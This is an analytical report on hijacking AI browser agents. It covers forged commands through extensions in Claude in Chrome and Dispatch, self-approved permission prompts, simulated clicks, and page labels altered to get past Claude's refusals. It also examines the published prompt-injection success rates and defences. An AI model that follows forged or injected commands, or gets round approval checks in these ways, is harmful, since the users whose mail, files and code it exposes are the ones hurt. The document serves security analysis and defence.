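Agents built into the browser can have more access than extensions, as the results for Chrome and Comet show. But the attack gained no more access through the built-in agents in Edge and Opera Neon than through Claude in Chrome, which is an extension. The damage seems to depend less on where the agent is installed than on which functions the vendor lets the trusted page use.

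"Direct the agent" is also a broad category, which can cover anything the agent can do in the user's accounts. In one demonstration, according to Trent, the extension made an agent summarise the user's emails and send the summary to the attacker. An attack with a "no" under local files can therefore still do harm.

The published accounts disagree slightly about what the victim has to do. The Hacker News mentions a single click once the extension is installed in the text of its article, but lists the attack in a table as needing no clicks. Unit 42's description of the Chrome case may explain the difference. The user had to click a button to open the Gemini panel, but didn't have to click on anything from the attacker.

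The evidence is firmest for the Chrome and Edge flaws. Both have CVEs, and Google fixed Chrome in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July. The other three findings rest on Forever Security's own account. Trent mentions bounties from those vendors but no patches. A bounty suggests that a vendor accepted the report, but it doesn't show that the vendor fixed the flaw.

### ThisBash

The next case went beyond the browser. In March 2026 Anthropic launched Dispatch, which lets people send tasks from a phone for Claude to carry out on their desktop computer. The agent in the Claude Desktop app can use local files, connected services and other programs, and run commands.

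Anthropic's help page *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that connecting a phone agent to a desktop agent creates a chain in which a manipulated instruction could lead to actions that are hard or impossible to undo. It tells users to make sure they trust every app and service in the chain.

The chain included another step that the page didn't mention. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* reported that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to the feature. An extension that could run scripts on that site could therefore send orders to the desktop agent as if they came from the user.

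In this case, Dispatch trusted the login and did not separately check whether the user wanted a command to run on a computer. A signed-in session shows that someone logged in to the account from that browser at some point. This may be enough to show the user's old conversations, but it is weak evidence that the user wants a command to run now.

In the test, the researchers used a script to tell Claude to install an unfamiliar software package. Claude did not do so right away, but installed it after the script sent a reassuring message that appeared to come from the user. The package opened the Calculator app, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker can run code. It could just as easily have stolen any files that Claude had permission to access on the machine.

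According to Anthropic's documentation, Dispatch forwards permission requests to the user and denies them automatically after ten minutes without an answer. In the test, this approval step failed because the requests appeared in the web page that the extension controlled, so the script approved them itself.

*Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists several preconditions for the attack. The victim must have an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai and must be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on. The computer must be awake with the desktop app open. The extension need not have been malicious when the user installed it, since an attacker could compromise an update or exploit a flaw in an honest extension.

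The researchers ran the test with the browser and the desktop app on one computer. They argue that, through Dispatch, an extension on one computer could also run code on another that is signed in to the same account. They didn't demonstrate this, but it is plausible because Dispatch is designed to carry instructions between devices.

If the attack works, it would matter most to employers. An employee might use a personal Claude account on both a home computer and a work laptop. A malicious extension in the home browser could then reach the company's source code and passwords, even if the company strictly controls the extensions on its own machines. Forever Security, which sells protection for such machines, reports that some of its customers' work computers have personal accounts with Dispatch turned on across devices.

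### Has Anthropic retired Dispatch?

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. According to the researchers, Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later but closed the report as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. On 13 October, Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Dispatch was still running in early December 2026.

It missed that target. On 4 November Weizman wrote that the flaw was still exploitable. Two days later The Hacker News noted that, according to the help page, Dispatch was closed to new users, though some existing users could keep using it for the time being.

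*Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Anthropic emailed users on 30 November to announce a gradual shutdown of Dispatch starting on 7 December. *Claude Dispatch migrieren* (Januschewsky, 2026) adds that each account gets its own end date with seven days' notice, and that Dispatch works as usual until then. Some users will therefore still have Dispatch after 7 December, and even the first accounts will lose it almost seven months after the researchers' report.

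Closing Dispatch will remove this path, but Weizman argues that the cause will remain: "Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but not the design behind it." According to Weizman, Cowork sessions allow the same attack, as does Remote Control, which lets people steer a Claude Code session on their computer from elsewhere. Januschewsky recommends Remote Control and Cowork in the cloud as replacements for Dispatch, so some users may move from one affected feature to another.

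This claim has less support than the one about Dispatch, because the write-up includes no test of either feature. Both features also differ from Dispatch in ways that could limit an attack. A Cowork session in the cloud runs on Anthropic's servers, so taking it over wouldn't necessarily give an attacker access to the user's computer. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list an option added on 25 June that lets administrators of Team and Enterprise plans require people to verify a device before they use it to view or steer a Remote Control session.

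Device verification could stop an unknown home computer from steering a work machine, but it is less clear that it would help against an extension in a verified device's browser. An employer's settings also wouldn't normally govern an employee's personal account, which is the case that worries Forever Security most.

### Couldn't a malicious extension do this damage anyway?

BragJack and ThisBash both start with a hostile extension in the victim's browser. Unit 42 acknowledges that such attacks often attract little interest because the victim first has to install the extension. Another objection is that an attacker whose extension is already installed may not need the agent. Weizman concedes that a malicious extension is already a serious compromise. Even without an AI agent, it can read sensitive pages, steal information and act in the accounts where the user is signed in.

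The objection is a serious one for Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, where the attack gave control of the agent and nothing else on Forever Security's list. An extension that already has permission to change every page the user visits can read the user's mail without the agent. The agent may save the attacker some work, since a request in plain English can replace code written for each website, but it adds little to what the extension could already do.

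An extension with narrower permissions gains more from controlling the agent. For example, an extension that can change only the AI vendor's website can't access the user's mail directly. If the agent can, controlling it gives the extension access to accounts that the browser would otherwise block.

The objection mostly fails for Chrome, Comet and Dispatch. Permission to alter web pages doesn't let an extension read the user's files or switch on the camera without asking, let alone run programs on the computer. In these cases the agent supplied those powers. The severity scores of 8.8 for the Chrome flaw and 4.2 for the Edge flaw fit this difference.

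An attacker could also realistically get the required extension installed. Unit 42 reports that attackers have put growing numbers of malicious extensions in official stores in recent years, and that many people can install one before the store removes it. Others have hijacked or bought legitimate extensions and sent harmful updates to people who already had them.

Even so, an attack that needs a malicious extension is much harder to carry out than one that needs only a visit to a website. People open unfamiliar pages all day, but they rarely install extensions and can check which ones they have. Attacks through content the agent reads are also easy to start, since an email or a calendar invitation can be enough, as Notebookcheck points out in its account of Zenity's attacks. Of the command-channel flaws described here, ShadowPrompt was the easiest to exploit, because a user who had installed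 only Anthropic's extension could lose control of the agent by opening a page.

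## Why did one flaw in Claude in Chrome survive several updates?

Anthropic's January 2026 fix for ShadowPrompt stopped ordinary websites from sending commands to Claude in Chrome, but the extension still treated any command from claude.ai as the user's own. In May, Anthropic changed the extension at least twice to limit what an attacker could do by abusing that trust. The security companies LayerX and Manifold Security found ways around the changes because the extension still didn't verify who had sent a command.

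| Released in 2026 | Version | Change or finding |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 1.0.41 | Anthropic stops accepting tasks from claude.ai's subdomains |
| 22 April | 1.0.69 | LayerX finds that other extensions can send tasks through claude.ai itself |
| 6 May | 1.0.70 | Anthropic adds approval steps, which LayerX gets around |
| By 21 May | 1.0.72 | Outside callers can start only nine fixed tasks, but Manifold starts them with a simulated click |
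| 7 July | 1.0.80 | Manifold and The Hacker News find the code that Manifold reported unchanged |

A slow release process doesn't explain the delay. Between late April and early July the version number rose by eleven in about eleven weeks.

### ClaudeBleed

On 27 April, LayerX reported the flaw it calls ClaudeBleed. Claude in Chrome accepted tasks from any script running in the claude.ai page. Other extensions can add scripts to that page, and the Claude extension couldn't distinguish them from Anthropic's own. The entry point seems to have been the same introductory feature that ShadowPrompt abused.

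LayerX stress that their test extension declared no permissions, but that doesn't mean it had no access. According to The Hacker News, the attack requires an extension that can run a script on claude.ai, and users can see in Chrome's settings which extensions have access to that site. An extension that asks for access to one chatbot's website looks fairly harmless, but ClaudeBleed let such an extension reach the user's mail, files and code.

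In LayerX's takeover demonstrations, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and took source code from a private GitHub repository. It also summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but nothing tied a confirmation to a particular action, so the researchers' script could give the confirmation itself. Claude also consistently refused some requests, such as sharing an organisation's file with an outsider. LayerX got past such refusals by changing the labels on the web page so that Claude mistook a harmful action for a routine one.

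CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, considered the altered page the most sophisticated part of the attack. Sharma argued that a company can't protect an agent just by monitoring its prompts, since the agent's actions may look legitimate given what it sees. That is a fair point about agents in general, but in this attack the altered labels mattered only because the extension had already accepted a command from an untrusted source.

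Anthropic replied on 28 April that LayerX's report duplicated an earlier one. It said developers had already merged a fix that removed the affected message handler, the code that received these tasks, and that the fix would ship in an upcoming release. Removing the handler would have blocked this route of attack regardless of what the attacker's script did.

### An approval box in version 1.0.70

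Version 1.0.70, released nine days after LayerX's report, still contained the handler. Instead of removing it, Anthropic had added approval prompts, which appeared in the side panel before Claude followed an outside command that required it to open a site, use a page or summarise its contents.

This was an improvement because the browser isolates the side panel from web pages, so a script on claude.ai can't press the panel's buttons. Dispatch lacked this protection.

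But users of the "Act without asking" mode never saw the approval box, so it didn't protect them. LayerX found that their extension could detect when this mode was on, and that the original attack still worked in it. They could also open a separate Claude session that behaved as if the mode were on, even for a user who had chosen to approve each action. The update added no check on how such a session began. Borah (2026) reports in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, that the bypass came within a day of the update.

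LayerX concluded that Anthropic had treated a symptom of the flaw, which was that forged commands could run without the user noticing. The underlying cause was that the extension didn't require proof of who had sent a command. Asking users to approve each action would prevent some attacks, but it wouldn't protect users who had turned off approval requests or who approved them without reading.

It is unclear why Anthropic kept the handler. A plausible reason is that claude.ai used it to launch demonstrations for new users, so removing it would have meant rebuilding or giving up that feature. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions about the flaw and the fix.

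### Nine tasks and a simulated click

Anthropic's next repair went further by letting the page choose only from a list of nine tasks, whose wording Anthropic had written into the extension. Before, the extension had accepted any text from the page. Three of the tasks were practice prompts for new users, three worked on the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three worked on the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar. The list was part of the response to ClaudeBleed, and Manifold examined it in version 1.0.72.

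The list removed the most dangerous part of ClaudeBleed. Attackers could no longer use this path to name a file to share or write an email for Claude to send. The list also stopped them from arguing with Claude while posing as the user, which Weizman calls prompt forcing. The Hacker News called the list "a real improvement". It did more than the approval box because it applied in every approval mode.

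The page could still start one of the nine tasks, however, and on 21 May Manifold reported that it could do so without the user's involvement. The extension was supposed to start a task when the user clicked a button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check, so a script from another extension could simulate the click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the list limited which tasks could be requested without limiting who could request them.

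An outsider who starts one of the nine tasks is using the user's authority on other sites, so the flaw still counts as takeover-class. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, one task finds promotional emails in Gmail and clicks their unsubscribe links, and the tasks can also change sales leads in Salesforce. But the attacker can't choose the tasks' wording, and a task that reads the user's mail doesn't automatically send it to the attacker. LayerX's researchers couldn't see into the side panel and had to infer from sent emails and shared files that their commands had worked. The published accounts of Manifold's finding don't show the nine tasks delivering private data to an attacker.

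Manifold scored the flaw by approval mode:

| Approval mode | CVSS score | What happens to a forged task |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before acting, then the default | 7.7 (High) | The user has to approve it before Claude reads anything |
| Act without asking | 9.6 (Critical) | Claude carries it out without asking |

The difference between the scores makes sense, since the approval box is the only obstacle to the attack. Manifold assigned the scores itself, and they seem rather high. The Edge flaw in BragJack, which also let a hostile extension direct the agent, has a score of 4.2. Different people scored the two flaws, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but 9.6 is high for an attack that needs a hostile extension and is limited to nine prewritten tasks.

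Manifold classified the simulated click as indirect prompt injection, using OWASP's list of risks for language models. The label fits poorly because the attacker supplies no text. Claude receives a prompt that Anthropic wrote, and the attacker fakes only the user's request for it, so training a model to recognise hostile text wouldn't help. Manifold got the same result with the side panel set to Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, as one would expect from a fault in the extension.

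### The unsafe permission setting

Manifold also found that when the side panel opened, something outside it could set whether it asked for approval. If this setting was to skip approvals, the panel skipped them without asking the user to confirm the change. A red warning banner appeared only after the session had started.

According to The Hacker News, only Claude in Chrome could supply this setting directly, not a web page or another extension. It did so for scheduled tasks, which the user has told Claude to run unattended. An attacker would need another flaw to reach the setting, so this weakness could make another attack worse but was not a working attack by itself.

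Anthropic used this reasoning to close the report as informative. The argument is partly sound, since a bounty programme can't treat every fragile piece of code as a vulnerability. But it assumes that outsiders can't reach a part that Anthropic meant only for its own use, and they had already done so with ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed. LayerX had also started a session without approvals in version 1.0.70. By July, The Hacker News saw no direct way to do that from outside, which suggests that Anthropic had blocked LayerX's method, though neither Anthropic nor LayerX seems to have confirmed it.

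### How the reports closed while the code stayed the same

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports the day after receiving them and later closed both. It closed the report on simulated clicks because it was already tracking the underlying trust problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix." So Anthropic did not consider the nine-task list a full fix.

It is harder to explain why the code had not changed by July. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked the internal report meant to cover the complete fix as resolved before 9 June. But when Manifold checked version 1.0.80 on 7 July, the code that handled the click and the code that opened the side panel were byte-for-byte identical to the versions it had reported in May, eight releases earlier.

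The Hacker News downloaded version 1.0.80 from the Chrome Web Store, unpacked it and checked all 90 of its JavaScript files. The click handler still didn't distinguish a person's click from a script's, and the panel still accepted the setting that skipped approvals. This check makes the July evidence fairly strong, because it doesn't depend on the company that found the flaws. As of 14 July, neither finding had a CVE, an advisory from Anthropic or a patch.

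Outsiders can't tell whether "resolved" meant that Anthropic had scheduled a repair or that it had judged the remaining risk acceptable. The wording matters less than the reliance of several reports on one internal record. LayerX's report was a duplicate of an earlier one, and Anthropic closed Manifold's by pointing to ClaudeBleed. Forever Security's report on Dispatch also ended as a duplicate, according to The Hacker News. Grouping reports by their common cause is sensible, but if someone marks the common record as resolved after a partial repair, no open record covers the rest of the flaw.

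### What would repair the cause

LayerX and Manifold recommended several changes. They amount to four general rules for any agent that takes commands from another program.

One fix is to verify the sender. LayerX suggests that the extension accept only signed requests, and accept messages from named extensions instead of from everything on a website. Verification is difficult on a web page, though, because a hostile script in the page may be able to use any signing secret the page holds. The secret would have to be kept where other extensions can't reach it, such as in the Claude extension's own side panel.

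Another rule is to require a real user gesture. Manifold says one added line would make the extension reject clicks generated by a script. This would have stopped the attack they demonstrated, and it is hard to see a good reason for leaving it out. The fix is still narrow, because a person may click without knowing what the click will start. The extension should therefore also show the user the task before running it.

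Approvals also need limits. LayerX recommends that each approval apply to one specific action and expire after one use. A user who lets Claude open a document hasn't agreed to let Claude share it. If the approval names the action, the file and the recipient, nobody can reuse it for a different request. Version 1.0.70 moved approvals into the side panel, which addressed a separate part of the problem, who could press the button.

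Finally, less trusted code shouldn't be able to affect the permission state. Manifold proposes that the side panel always open in the mode that asks for approval. Scheduled tasks would need an exception, since nobody is there to approve them. The extension could record the user's decision when the task is created and look it up when the task starts, so it would never have to rely on a setting that arrives with the request.

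Anthropic originally planned a simpler fix than any of these, in which the extension would take no tasks from claude.ai. It then wouldn't need to work out which script on the page had sent a task. New users would have to start the demonstrations from the side panel, which seems a minor inconvenience.

### Is the flaw fixed now?

Borah wrote on 4 September that ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed "are closed". The article names the version that fixed ShadowPrompt, 1.0.41, but for ClaudeBleed it names only the partial fix in 1.0.70 and doesn't mention Manifold's findings. It cites no retest. Borah works at Akto, which sells security for AI agents.

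The statement is right only in the narrow sense that, by July, a web page could no longer send Claude arbitrary text through the path LayerX reported. If it means that the extension now checks who is sending it instructions, it is wrong, or at least unsupported. The July inspections found that the extension did not do this, and no later source describes a fix.

Forever Security's BragJack research, published twelve days after Borah's article, also suggests that the weakness remained, because it included an attack on Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports a $600 bounty for that finding but doesn't identify which versions of the extension were affected or fixed. Forever Security may have tested an older version, so BragJack doesn't prove that the weakness was still there in September.

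The extension has changed a good deal since the July inspections. With the general release on 26 August, Anthropic introduced automatic approval for actions that a classifier rates as safe and in line with the user's request. The classifier should help when a web page diverts Claude from its task, but it may help much less against a forged command, because the forged command takes the place of the user's request. For example, if an attacker forges a command to tidy the inbox, opening Gmail would be in line with that command.

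Automatic approval also affects the 7.7 score, which Manifold gave when the default mode showed the user an approval box before a forged task could read anything. Under the new default, Claude doesn't ask before taking actions classified as safe. If the simulated click still works, some users may have lost the box that protected them in July. But the classifier now gives some protection to people who would otherwise have turned approvals off. Anthropic's announcement reports tests against hostile web content, but none in which another extension sends the command.

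Anthropic's public notes do little to settle the question. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* for August to December 2025 list new features by date, without version numbers or security fixes. The extension's Chrome Web Store page, Anthropic's *Claude*, gives a version number and a date, but the changes it described in June 2026 were also all features. It showed 9 million users then, three times the figure Koi gave for ShadowPrompt.

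No one appears to have publicly retested Manifold's findings on any version after 1.0.80. Anthropic may have fixed both flaws since July without announcing it. If so, it could confirm this by naming the version that fixed them, as Google and Microsoft did for the Chrome and Edge flaws.

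## How often do injected instructions succeed, and what do the published rates measure?

With safeguards on, Anthropic's published attack success rate for browser use fell from 11.2% in August 2025 to zero in July 2026. Claude became harder to deceive in that time, but Anthropic also changed the test. With much the same protection, one model's attack success rate was 1.4% on an early test and 16.7% on a later one. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who attacked, how many attempts they had and what counted as a success.

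### How testers arrive at a rate

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, reports the model's test results. For the browser test, Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to assemble 129 web environments in which a page contained hostile instructions. The agent went through each environment ten times, and a program checked whether it had done what the attacker wanted.

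Without safeguards, 31.5% of injection attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the test environments. The second rate is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

Settings with no obvious connection to security can also change the result. The 31.5% rate applies when Opus 4.8 reasons in writing before it acts, which Anthropic calls thinking. With thinking off, the rate was 17.8%. In a coding test in the same card, thinking instead lowered the rate, from 17.44% to 7.03%.

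Anthropic counts only the attacks that the model encountered, because planted text can't succeed if the agent never opens the page it is on. This makes it easier to compare models that take different routes through a website. However, the rate doesn't measure the chance that a day's browsing ends in a takeover, which also depends on how often the agent meets a hostile page.

The success rate depends most on the attacker's skill. A fixed attacker replays a prepared list of texts, while an adaptive attacker revises them after seeing how the agent responds. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, supplies an automated attacker for Anthropic's coding tests. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that this attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied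 attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a realistic threat, partly because it had practised on the scenarios in the test. That is a fair reason not to treat its 90.93% success rate as a forecast. But the weaker attacker had practised on them too, so practice doesn't explain why the stronger one succeeded more often.

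Testers also choose which protections to leave on. Rates "without safeguards" measure the model alone, which is useful for research, but Anthropic's Cowork product never runs without them. A test may also leave out the user's approval. Anthropic ran all its August 2025 tests in a mode where the agent mostly acted without asking, so the results may overstate the risk for people who check each step.

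### Anthropic's figures, test by test

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The 2026 figures are for models with thinking on.

| Published | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in the pilot | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
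| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, stronger safeguards | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 environments, stronger safeguards | 3.70% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Harder test, safeguards of November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

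In August 2025 Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, and its new safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to 0%. The test gave little information about other types of attack.

The November test used an attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. The August safeguards, which had halved the rate on the August test, lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Newer safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

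By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original browser test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the extra safeguards off, so Anthropic retired the test. This was reasonable, since a test can't show which new model is safest if every attack fails against all of them.

Anthropic then ran Opus 4.5 on the harder test, with the strongest safeguards that existed in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, about twelve times the 1.4% published that November. Harder attacks may not account for the whole difference, because Anthropic also turned thinking on for the new runs and replaced the model that graded the results with a more capable system and manual review. Still, the risk from a skilled attacker in late 2025 was probably far higher than 1.4%.

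The system card for Opus 4.8 gives an attack success rate of 0.5% with safeguards, while Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome gives "less than 0.08%" for the same model. The lower figure probably comes from a retest in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, where Opus 4.8 ran in auto mode. This mode combines a scan of incoming text with a check on the agent's actions. One attempt in 1,290 succeeded, or just under 0.08%. The model hadn't changed since May, so the lower rate doesn't show that Opus 4.8 itself had become better at resisting attacks.

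By contrast, the model itself seems to have improved between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In the July card, the rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.70% on the same environments. But newer models don't always do better. Mythos 5, which is more capable than Opus 5 in several areas, had a rate of 29.7%, while Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.93%. The red-teamers developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so some later models may have done well partly because the attacks weren't tailored to them.

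In September, the score for Fable 5.1 combined results from several models, because an older model answers when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content blocks a request to Fable. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 answered in 11% of the attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded roughly one time in six when Opus 4.8 answered, and fewer than one time in a hundred when Fable 5.1 did. The filter therefore made the agent easier to hijack, at least with the injection safeguards off. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, and one in 1,100 succeeded against Fable 5, again after Opus 4.8 had taken over.

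These results already describe an earlier version, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next one on 9 November.

### Why there is no league table of browser agents

Other companies have published much less. According to a June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and Google had published no injection figures for its Gemini models. Neither company had published a browser rate to compare with Anthropic's, so readers can't tell from these figures whether Claude in Chrome is safer than Atlas or Gemini in Chrome.

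A shared benchmark allows a rougher comparison of the models. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers, using attacks from public competitions. In the September results, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the other models, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

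The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, but it has no separate category for browser agents. It also needs to be updated regularly. The success rate for attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios.

### What 0.08% and 0% leave open

A rate of 0.08% sounds negligible, but an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

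1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.0008 and *n* at 1,000, this is 1 − 0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. With *p* at 0.5%, the rate in the original Opus 4.8 card, it would be more than 99%.

A measured success rate of zero is also uncertain, because a rare success may not have occurred during the test. The usual approach is to calculate the highest success rate, *p*, at which all *n* attempts would still fail at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value of *p* close to 3/*n*. For 1,290 attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.23%. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success.

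Both calculations assume independence, but Anthropic's results show that the attempts weren't independent. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts. If those successes had been spread at random, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 11 did. Some scenarios were much more dangerous than others, and repeating an easy one ten times adds little information.

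Counting scenarios instead of attempts is more cautious. Zero successes in 129 scenarios give an upper bound of about 2.3%, and zero in 110 give 2.7%. These bounds apply to the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would work. This evidence can't support even the hedged headline of The Decoder's article on July's result of zero successes, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

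Clustering also changes what 0.08% would mean for a mass attack. If an attacker sends the same email to a thousand users of the same agent, the outcomes are correlated, so the email might fail almost everywhere or work on many people. For the same average rate, the chance of at least one success is lower than the 55% expected from independent attempts, but an attacker who does succeed is likely to have more than one victim.

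The true odds could be higher or lower for other reasons. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better on later attempts. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The 3/*n* rule accounts for none of this. It covers only chance variation among attacks like those in the test, so it puts no upper limit on the success rate of a method the testers never thought of.

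### What outside researchers found

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, measured how much an attacker gains by adapting. It tested seven models on 1,024 tasks each in a sandbox, a closed test environment with invented private data. The planted instructions came mostly from real websites. If an instruction failed, an automated attacker could revise it and try again, up to 64 attempts in all.

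| Model | Original text | After revision | After revision, where the attack had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the original texts, but it failed on more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 5 once the attacker could adapt. A fixed test can therefore rank two models in the wrong order and understate the risk for both.

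Much of the gap between Sonnet 5's far worse result in BrowseSafe++ and the 0.93% in Anthropic's July card comes from what each figure counts. Many of the BrowseSafe++ attacks only had to alter the agent's answer, which is not a takeover. The last column, 7.90% for Sonnet 5, covers attacks that had to change something in the sandbox, and it counts tasks, not attempts. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the share of scenarios with at least one success, which was 9 of 129, or 7%. These two figures don't contradict each other, but the tests differ in too many ways for their closeness to mean much.

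Chen and colleagues also asked the models, separately from the tasks, to check pages for planted instructions. In about 74% of the cases where a model had followed an instruction during a task, the same model flagged it as an attack in the separate check. A model that scores well at recognising attacks may therefore still follow them during a task.

A low attack rate also doesn't show that an agent is useful, since an agent that refused to read anything would have an attack rate of zero. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model at spotting attacks in *BrowseSafe++*, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Anthropic's browser tables don't include figures for false alarms or completed tasks, either of which would make the attack rates easier to judge.

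Perplexity, which makes Comet, competes with some of the companies whose models it tested. The study tested models in a sandbox rather than finished products with all their safeguards, so it gives no success rate for Comet, Atlas or Claude in Chrome.

In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured whether the user would notice the attack. They built environments in which an agent had to move through many pages to finish a task. They simplified the controls needed for the harmful actions, so that an agent wouldn't count as safe just because it couldn't operate them. Their main target was DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with public weights. In the longest tasks on a mock code-hosting site, the attack achieved its whole goal in 66.67% of runs.

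In Liu and colleagues' web tests, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task in 47.62% of runs, compared with 17.46% for the best of six earlier attacks. These runs are worse for the victim, who is less likely to notice the attack, but an ordinary success rate counts them like any other success. The percentages are imprecise, since one reported rate of 66.67% appears to come from only 24 runs. The researchers didn't test a commercial browser agent, so their figures don't show how often attacks on one would succeed.

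Researchers from Northeastern University and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, built a system to search automatically for working injections rather than measure how often they succeed (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026, *MUZZLE*). They ran it on four web applications in a sandbox, with ten harmful goals, three language models and two agent programs, and it found 44 attacks. Three crossed from one application to another, the pattern closest to a takeover as defined here.

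The 44 attacks can't be turned into a percentage, because nobody knows how many there were to find. They do show that new attacks can be found without a person choosing the page and writing the text by hand. Good results against a fixed list of attacks are therefore less reassuring, since an attacker could use a similar search to look for one that isn't on the list.

### How a near-zero rate and a working attack can both be true

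Zenity's demonstrations showed that particular attacks on Claude in Chrome worked, while Anthropic's rates are averages over attacks it selected. A researcher can fail a hundred times, publish the one success and still have found a real danger, because an attacker can also keep trying until an attack works. The average doesn't reflect that success if the test contains no similar scenario.

The dates and settings differed too. Zenity Labs reported its email attack in December 2025. Anthropic's best safeguards from November 2025 let through 16.7% of attacks when later measured on the harder test, so a success at that time is no surprise. Zenity's published account covers sessions with approvals switched off and sessions that asked the user first, whereas Anthropic's zeros come from auto mode. If the email attack still worked in auto mode, it would show a gap in the test but wouldn't make the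 published zero false.

The rate also counts every successful attack equally, even though one that leaks a user's whole mailbox matters more to that user than many harmless ones. Anthropic checked the few attacks that got past its newest safeguards in August and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios, which is somewhat reassuring.

In every browser test described here, the hostile text reached the model through a web page. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether an agent is safe from flaws like ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed, which use the command channel to deliver an attacker's instructions as if they came from the user.

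A success rate would also describe such a flaw poorly, because the forged command works almost every time until someone adds the missing check.

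## Which defences limit the harm when the agent is deceived?

Several defences limit the harm a hostile page or email can do through a browser agent. The developer trains the model to resist planted instructions, a detector scans the text, and another check reviews the agent's subsequent actions. Site permissions and approval prompts restrict what the agent can do in the user's accounts. Most of these defences do little against a forged command.

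### Training the model

Anthropic trains Claude on a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and detectors. This protection adds no delays or extra questions for the user.

However, a library can only contain attacks that somebody has found. Training also helps little when the attacker's text contains no instruction. If a user asks an agent to buy the kettle that reviewers like best, a fake review can change which one the agent buys by supplying false information. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this data injection. The model can't simply learn to ignore the reviews, because the user told it to use them.

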